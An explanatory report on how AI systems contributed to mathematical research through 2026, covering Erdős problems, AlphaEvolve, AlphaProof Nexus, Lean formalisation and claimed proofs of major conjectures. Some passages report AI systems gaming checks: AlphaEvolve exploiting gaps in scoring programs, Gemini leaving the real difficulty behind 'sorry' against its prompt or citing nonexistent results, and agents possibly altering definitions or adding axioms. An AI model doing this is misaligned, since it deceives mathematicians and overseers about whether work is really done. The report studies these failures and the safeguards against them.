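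Feng and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by reading Aletheia's logs. Its solution to Problem 1089 matched a remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, who seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. The logs never show Aletheia opening that paper, but its sequel appears in them many times, and the team considers this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism. For Problem 659, the logs showed that Aletheia hadn't opened a 2014 blog post containing most of the solution. But logs don't show what was in a model's training data, so the team couldn't rule out that the solution had leaked in that way.

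The earlier source may not be a research paper. Aletheia's solution to Problem 397 turned out to be essentially the answer to a question on a selection test for China's olympiad team.

Rediscovery is common enough to affect any count of new results. *From Solvers to Research* draws on public tables of AI work on Erdős problems. Among problems where people had made no significant contribution, it lists 57 with no comparable literature and 24 where someone found comparable literature afterwards. So about 30% of the work that could have looked new at first had some precedent. The true share may be higher, because more old papers could still turn up. However, comparable literature doesn't always contain the whole solution.

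Careful preparation doesn't remove the problem. For First Proof, a test in February 2026, eleven mathematicians chose questions whose answers they had proved but not yet published. Contestants soon found a partial proof of one answer in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, who had set the question and overlooked it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, records that one was removed as late as October 2026 because its answer was already in the literature.

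### What is a forgotten solution worth?

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, dismissed GPT-5's ten results as answers scraped off the internet. Finding an old solution can save people from repeating the work, even though it isn't a discovery. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students. He eventually found that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976, in a paper titled only "On a problem of P. Erdős".

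Failed searches can be useful too. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting reports when language models had searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the problem is probably still open. It is soft because a model can miss a paper in one search and find it in another, as GPT-5 did with Alon's.

The gain from avoiding repeated work is limited. If a share *d* of a field's work goes into repeating known results, ending the repetition multiplies its output by 1/(1 − *d*), assuming the saved time is equally productive. With *d* = 10%, output rises by about 11%, and even with *d* = 50% it only doubles. The yearly number of results would jump once, with no lasting rise in its growth rate.

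Recall could add more by supplying a missing step in a new proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that once or twice a model had pointed him to an existing result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* describes AI systems as still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature, and whether such recombination counts as frontier work is a separate question.

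Finding old solutions also helps mathematicians decide what to work on. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through literature search. When Bloom started his list, he hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that would show the limits of what mathematicians know.

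## What can automated testing of conjectures do?

People had to correct the theorem that Google DeepMind's Aletheia misstated when it solved Erdős Problem 652. Automated conjecture testing leaves more of this work to a machine. Someone writes the problem in a form that a program can check. A model then proposes a candidate, and the program tests it. The system keeps candidates that pass or come close, and the model uses the results to propose new ones. This repeats until a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out.

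As with separate attempts at one problem, a model that is usually wrong can still be useful in this loop if the checker rarely accepts a bad answer. The checker's reliability depends on what it has to check.

### Searching for objects with a score

Suppose we want a network on five points with as many lines as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four lines. A program can score each candidate by counting its lines and subtracting a penalty for each forbidden shape. The simplest search changes one line at a time and keeps any change that raises the score, but it easily gets stuck. If one point has a line to each of the other four, the network has four lines, and any fifth line makes a triangle. A pentagon has five lines and contains neither forbidden shape, but no single change turns the first network into a pentagon.

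AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches among computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues argue in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that many of the best mathematical objects have a short description in code, while the countless mediocre ones where a search gets stuck often don't. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a scoring program supplied by the user runs the new versions, and those that score well become starting points for the next round.

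But each call to a language model is slow and expensive, and an ordinary search can test a huge number of networks in the same time. So for most problems the team had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for good objects. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and it is scored on the best object it finds. A single call to the model can then lead to millions of quick tests.

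The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mainly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. By Quanta Magazine's count, it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, which leaves eight where it fell short.

The improvements can be very small. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. In a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime and the arithmetic wraps around at the edges, they already knew of sets of size ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² plus an unspecified multiple of *p*. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets no larger than ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛. For *p* = 101, that is at most 266,501 points, nearly all of which come from the two terms that mathematicians already knew.

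The trial is more impressive for its breadth. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians involved, told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work, whereas his team needed a day or two and often wasn't expert in the field. Still, Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the subject.

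Even a small hint could greatly improve the results. On a problem related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve kept producing inferior constructions until the team told it that a specific better size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. It then found several constructions of that size. Nobody can give this hint for an open problem, so tests on problems with known answers may overstate the system's ability if the prompt includes the target.

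The scoring program can also have loopholes that give invalid answers high scores. If a curve must stay above zero everywhere and the program tests it at only 1,000 places, the search may settle on a curve that dips below zero between them. The team saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this sort and called it a "cheating phenomenon".

Many problems also have a part that a search for objects can't solve. One of the 67 asks for the largest constant that makes a certain inequality true for every non-negative function. Before the trial, mathematicians knew that this constant lay between 1.28 and 1.50992. A search can lower the upper bound by finding a new function, but raising the lower bound requires a proof that covers every non-negative function.

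For the three-dimensional Kakeya sets, the team used two other Google systems to produce the proof. Deep Think derived a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's construction and proved it, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that people could have found with standard ideas if someone had taken the time to work out the right combination. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

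### Searching for proofs that Lean accepts

Lean can check a proof about all functions or all whole numbers, so it can be used on far more problems than a numerical score can. But it gives much less guidance during the search, because a proof with one small gap fails just as a hopeless one does.

AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, can work around this. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) start it with a Lean file that states the theorem and has the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of any missing piece, so it can check the rest of an outline before the proof is complete. Gemini writes an outline, Lean returns error messages, and Gemini makes repairs. If gaps remain at the end of a session, Gemini adds notes on what it has learned and the next session starts from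 there. The basic version of the system consists of many copies of this loop running separately.

The full version adds AlphaProof, which tries to fill individual gaps and sometimes proves that a gap can't be filled because the claim in it is false. It also uses a cheaper Gemini model to compare outlines for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these comparisons into chess-style ratings and uses them to choose which outlines to develop. The ratings estimate progress, but they rest only on a model's comparisons, and Lean must still verify the finished proof.

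Erdős Problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. It concerns the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, and the numbers that do so in base 4, which begin 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of one number from each list make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far we count. Gemini guessed that they don't and outlined a proof. AlphaProof filled every gap except the one containing most of the difficulty. Gemini then split that gap into smaller claims, using the fact that powers of 3 and 4 sometimes nearly coincide, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 do, and AlphaProof proved them all.

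The team ran the full version on 353 Erdős problems that already had a Lean statement. It solved nine, each for a few hundred dollars of computing. Two of the nine are questions from 1970 that other mathematicians had written papers about, and two others are variants of listed problems. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Aarhus University says its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for the system, checked its solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs. The successes were mostly in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library of existing mathematics is mature.

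Failed runs show why the strict check matters. Gemini often restated the theorem in slightly different words as a helper claim and marked that claim "sorry", leaving the whole difficulty of the problem unresolved, even when the prompt prohibited this. In other runs it left a gap and described the missing claim as an established result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A hurried reader might have accepted either argument if it had been written in ordinary prose.

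The benefit of the full version's added complexity is less clear. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the basic version on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all of them, though at greater cost on the hardest. Versions with smaller Gemini models solved none, nor did AlphaProof alone. Because the full version had already solved all nine, this comparison couldn't show whether the basic version can solve problems that the full version can't.

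*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models, equipped with a few simple tools, on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, although Opus was also the newer model. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, letting the models search 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, perhaps because hardly anyone has written about these conjectures.

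### Generating new conjectures

Programs proposed conjectures long before language models did. In 1996 a program called Graffiti conjectured a bound on the number of endpoints in a certain kind of tree inside a network, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it 30 years later. Tsoukalas and colleagues have also come close to combining conjecture and proof. AlphaEvolve experiments helped them formulate two variants of a famous conjecture about reconstructing a network from its parts, and AlphaProof Nexus proved one of them.

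Sometimes the new conjecture is a by-product. In October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain sets of permutations (the possible orders of a deck of cards). By morning it had written about 50 lines of code that did well. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the mathematicians studied this case, they found that the sets formed enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which they had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for.

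A machine can discard many false conjectures by testing examples, but some hold for many examples before one fails. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

It is much harder to check whether a conjecture is worth proving. A program can produce true statements forever, but nearly all of them will be dull. People already propose more conjectures than others examine. Adamczewski found that one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the 492 OEIS conjectures, and that for 47% of them the catalogue lists no links or references for the sequence. A system that posed and answered its own questions could prove a million new theorems a year and add almost nothing to the rate of discovery.

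### Translating mathematics into Lean

AlphaProof Nexus starts from a statement in Lean, but mathematicians write nearly all their work in ordinary language. Autoformalisation uses AI systems to translate this work into Lean. It could help check existing proofs, including those that language models write in prose, and could enlarge the library of definitions and theorems that later proofs build on.

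In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the output was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The following month, *LeanMarathon* (2026) reported better results on a smaller job. Its system formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean.

A far larger success, on Fermat's Last Theorem, followed in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on a great deal of earlier work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

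According to a timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other mathematics. The agents worked from a shared graph of statements, similar to the graph of facts in Danus. Earlier attempts without this platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project. Before the agents tried to prove a statement, some of them usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished it that evening.

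They wasted little work because they followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument. About 97% of the theorems they proved ended up in the final proof, compared with at most 21% of the facts in the Danus matroid run, where the system had no proof to follow. Translating a known proof, even an extremely long one, is a different task from finding a new one.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was leading a five-year, £1 million project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that he compiled Anthropic's code and ran a separate checker on it, which it passed. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from this, because he was already 99.9% sure the proof was right. He is excited instead by the prospect of machines going through less secure parts of the literature and finding arguments that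 rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down.

Buzzard had promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. He still has to do both, because Anthropic's code supplies neither. The code also isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

On 9 November, Anthropic researchers announced that their agents could now do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. This is the company's own figure. The theorem's full Lean proof had also been public for two months, so a long proof that nobody had formalised would be a better test of speed.

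Formalisations in other subjects soon followed. In early November, the startup Axiom Math announced four, including the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Johan Commelin, who directs an organisation that supports Mathlib, told Quanta Magazine that Axiom's team had "done impressive things", and other independent experts were also satisfied.

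The most useful case so far may be Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He announced it in 2013, had to repair it, and eventually needed more than 500 pages. A Lean check completed by 10 November settled whether the repaired argument works, whereas almost nobody had doubted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

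Lean can guarantee that a coded statement follows from its axioms only if Lean itself works properly. It usually does, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, invalid proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 appears to accept because of a bug. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since released a fix.

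One protection against bugs in a proof checker is to run the same proof through several checkers. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Anthropic used two external checkers for Fermat's Last Theorem. Confidence in the roughly 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the non-profit that develops Lean has checked, also depends on trust in proof checkers.

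An AI agent may also undermine the check, deliberately or not, by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial or by adding an extra axiom. Adamczewski therefore had his models work in one sealed environment, compiled their proofs in another, and compared the results with his own copy of each statement in a third. When he rechecked Claude's 147 solutions with a different comparison program, the total fell to 144, mainly because five of the Lean statements had an unusual defect.

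These precautions can't verify that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one. Ordinary language can also be ambiguous. The original statement of Problem 125 used the word "density", which has several technical meanings, and AlphaProof Nexus first proved a result for an unintended meaning. After experts amended the statement, AlphaProof Nexus solved the corrected version too.

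A few mistranslated conjectures can greatly affect the results because they tend to be easier to solve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 coded conjectures are mistranslated, and a system solves 40 of those 50 but only 95 of the 950 correct ones. Then about 30% of its successes don't address the intended conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review all 44 of their OEIS solutions, and all passed. Adamczewski used the same collection without checking the statements further, and he thinks some are probably wrong.

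The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it takes one line and Mathlib already had a standard version. The main theorem of the Pharos result on rational curves is much harder to check for correct statement, because stating it takes thousands of lines.

A Lean certificate also doesn't show whether anyone understands the proof or should care about it. Anthropic's post says a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation for human readers. However, formal work can help with understanding. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found even its failed attempts useful, because Lean had checked the finished parts, which let them concentrate on the gaps.

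### Questions without a cheap check

Adamczewski estimates that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program could quickly test. Lean can check proofs of many of these statements, but only if someone can state them using definitions that are already in its library or short enough to add. A question about objects that nobody has formalised needs a lot of preparation first. Some conjectures may also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, and a system could work on one of those forever.

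Even when a problem is precise, a valuable answer can fail an automated check. According to the Collatz conjecture, we eventually reach 1 from any positive integer if we repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. If someone showed that an OEIS conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often accept this as the best available answer for now, because nobody has managed to prove or disprove Collatz. Such a result earns no credit in Adamczewski's test because it neither proves nor disproves the OEIS conjecture.

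Other questions can't be written as statements for Lean to check. A mathematician may ask why the same numbers appear in two distant subjects, or which of several definitions will make a theory simpler. A model can propose a new definition in seconds, but it may take other people years to find out whether it is a good one. In physics, a machine can check that a prediction follows from a theory, but this doesn't show that the prediction is true.

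## Which major open problems have AI systems solved or claimed to solve?

Many of the first Erdős problems that AI systems solved had stayed open because hardly anyone had worked on them. In May 2026, AI companies began announcing results on much harder problems, which many good mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The cases differ a lot in how much people guided the work and in how thoroughly outsiders have checked it.

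### Equal distances in the plane

Suppose we draw 100 points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly 1 cm apart. If the points form a ten-by-ten square grid with 1 cm between neighbours, there are 180 such pairs. If we shrink the spacing to a fifth of a centimetre, there are 268. Two points in this smaller grid are 1 cm apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

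Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no large arrangement of points in the plane has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a well-chosen grid. More precisely, he expected that for every ε > 0, *n* points have fewer than *n*^(1 + ε) such pairs once *n* is large enough. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + ε) such pairs for some fixed ε > 0. Mathematicians improved substantially on the model's construction within weeks, but nobody knows the best possible arrangement.

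OpenAI also published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and gave a streamlined version. Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. A sceptic might want more independent evidence, since OpenAI released the paper and one of its contributors, Jacob Tsimerman, joined the company two months later.

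The best such evidence is that other mathematicians soon used related techniques to prove new results. One result concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have seven different sums and nine different products, while 1, 2, 4 and 8 have ten sums and seven products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for large sets, at least one of the two counts must be nearly as big as the square of the set's size. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, found sets of real numbers for which this is false. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

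OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists four more papers that build on the disproof, two of them in computer science. People can rarely build on a proof they don't understand, so this reuse suggests that mathematicians have understood the model's idea as well as checked it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous conjecture was settled on 19 July. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) and is also a polynomial map.

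The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. If a map of two variables sends (*x*, *y*) to (*p*, *q*), the determinant is

(∂*p*/∂*x*)(∂*q*/∂*y*) − (∂*p*/∂*y*)(∂*q*/∂*x*).

In the example above, the determinant equals 1 everywhere. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original. The mathematician Stephen Smale put the conjecture on a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*.

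Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample on X. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he found it with Claude Fable 5, and he thanked a friend for asking about the problem. The counterexample is a short list of polynomials that anyone can check with ordinary algebra, by calculating the determinant and then showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two inputs with the same output. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

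Mathematicians disagreed more about what the result showed about AI. Andrew Blumberg thought it was exactly what he would expect from a machine, because computers can check polynomials that are too numerous for people to check. But even a computer cannot check them all. Three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are more than 10¹⁷¹ possibilities, and someone or something had to narrow the search. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki similarly cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt. It is unclear how much of the necessary insight came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

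### Astra's ten results

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it began rolling out in September as GPT-6 Astra. Some settle a long-standing problem, while others make substantial progress on one.

Two of the ten are easy to state. In the first, the mathematician Eugène Ehrhart asked how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is a grid point and its interior contains no other grid point. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5, achieved by a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Astra's proof gives the maximum volume in every dimension. The other, Erdős Problem 183, concerns networks in which a coloured line joins every pair of points. With two colours, six points are needed to guarantee a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. With three colours, 17 are needed. Astra proved that the number of points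 needed eventually grows faster than any fixed exponential as colours are added.

The other results include the first example of a group that can't be approximated by permutations of finite sets (a "non-sofic" group) and new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. OpenAI says the model generated all the mathematical arguments. People then worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. The company takes responsibility for their correctness. Specialists still have to confirm that the Lean statements match the original problems.

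Alpöge later reported that a publicly available Claude model had reproduced about half of the ten results. If so, OpenAI's unreleased model was not very far ahead of what anyone could already use. But reproducing a result is easier than finding it first, because the known answer is a hint, like the one that helped AlphaEvolve.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The next announcement involved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time.

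The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. If **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and **f** is an outside force, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = ν∆**u** − ∇*p* + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. The terms on the right represent the forces on it. Viscosity evens out differences in velocity, pressure pushes fluid toward areas of lower pressure, and **f** covers any other force, such as a spoon stirring the water. The second equation means that the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume.

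A flow's own motion may concentrate energy into smaller and smaller regions, while viscosity spreads the energy out again. Mathematicians want to know whether viscosity always keeps a three-dimensional flow smooth if it starts out smooth, or whether the flow can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time.

Under Charles Fefferman's official description, proving any one of four statements solves the Navier–Stokes problem. Two of them say that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. The other two say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved breakdown with a force. If the proof is right, it would settle the problem as Fefferman wrote it, but we still wouldn't know whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

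The Estonian technology commentator Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to produce the proof. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent. He cites an estimate that the computing and electricity cost at least $10 million. A few mathematicians coordinated the run but did not act as experts on its content. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

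Tristan Buckmaster of New York University gives a more complicated account. He spoke with OpenAI staff two days before the announcement on 8 September, and says they told him that a whole team had worked on the problem. By his account, the team started with the unforced problem, tried several approaches, and gave the model easier problems first. One of the easier problems involved the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

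Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working in the same area with help from several AI models. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, they posted papers proving that solutions of the Euler equations and two related systems can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups with rougher forces. He and Alpöge had planned to use the same approach on Navier–Stokes, and he says hardly anyone else was doing so. He became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force.

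Buckmaster was concerned partly because he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the model had been able to see the drafts or had trained on them. OpenAI denied that the model had looked up user data, but Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked again about training. He says he doesn't know whether anyone used their data and isn't accusing anyone. He also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

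The dispute over ideas remains even if the model never saw the drafts. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of his and Alpöge's progress had reached the company. If that news included the choice of a smooth force, it would have been a very useful hint, since choosing the right approach is often a large part of solving a problem. The agents would still have had to find the proof, but we couldn't credit them with finding it from the problem statement alone.

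The proof also needs more checking. A reader named Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from the proof in its paper. A Lean proof of the right statement would still establish the theorem, but it wouldn't verify the individual steps in the paper, so specialists have to examine the paper's argument separately. In early December, Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani* relayed a BBC report that people had not verified the solution with as much certainty as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

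### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^−*s*), for each prime *p*, so the function contains information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose real parts all lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these other zeros all have a real part of exactly ½.

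The positions of the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, about 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, a theorem of Lowell Schoenfeld guarantees that the error at a million is less than 550, and that the error for larger numbers never grows much faster than their square root. The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends this hypothesis to a family of related functions, called Dirichlet *L*-functions, which give similar information about primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. Many results in number theory depend on one of these hypotheses.

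### Two partial results

Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August an unreleased Claude model raised this figure to 67.2%. The result does not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all of these zeros lie on the line. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, quoted the result in a note that month.

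Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who was not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, and they found the new bound by combining several recent papers with one from 2000. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, including Alpöge, studied the proof, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

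Even a bound of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. These percentages describe the share of zeros on the line as we count further and further up, and there can be infinitely many exceptions even if their share shrinks toward zero percent. For example, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but they make up only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million, and their share keeps falling after that. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

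On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, along with hundreds of other results. Under this hypothesis, the real parts of the Riemann zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. The full Riemann hypothesis implies that this number can be ½. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see even the weaker hypothesis proved in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

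### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Almost everything we know about how they did it comes from this note. Serious work started on 6 October, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and the decisive step came on 15 November.

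Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about equations in finite number systems, which are often easier to work with than the whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting a zero of order *m* as *m* zeros. To show that an equation has few solutions, we can construct a polynomial of degree 12, for example, that has a zero of order at least 3 at every solution. The equation then has at most 12/3 = 4 solutions.

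We check the order of a zero by taking derivatives. This works for polynomials but not for whole numbers, since a number like 7 doesn't vary and so has no useful derivative. For decades this was an obstacle to applying the method to the original problem. Alpöge says he found a substitute for the derivatives, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, where he says it "far outpaced me". He says he is not yet an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used. He based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

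Alpöge seems to have contributed the general approach and Claude much of what made it work. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But Alpöge is the only witness to most of the collaboration, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He also used an unreleased version of Claude, so other mathematicians can check the proof but can't repeat the work that led to it.

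The announcement came in the same week as Anthropic's stock market debut. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation for it. People outside Anthropic have checked the proof, so the timing is no reason to doubt it.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines, without a readable version. Many reports said a written version would fill 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said this figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Business Standard.

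Nobody could read so much code, but the checkers had to confirm that the theorem in it was actually the Riemann hypothesis. This was fairly easy because Mathlib already had a standard statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Andrew Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

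A proof this long might also contain a hidden assumption or rely on a bug in Lean. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo tested for both. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), lists four checks he completed by 21 November. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel then accepted every file a second time. Finally, nanoda, an independently written proof checker, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result relies on.

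Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs whose output doesn't depend on a language model. He has published his scripts, and other people got the same results on their own computers.

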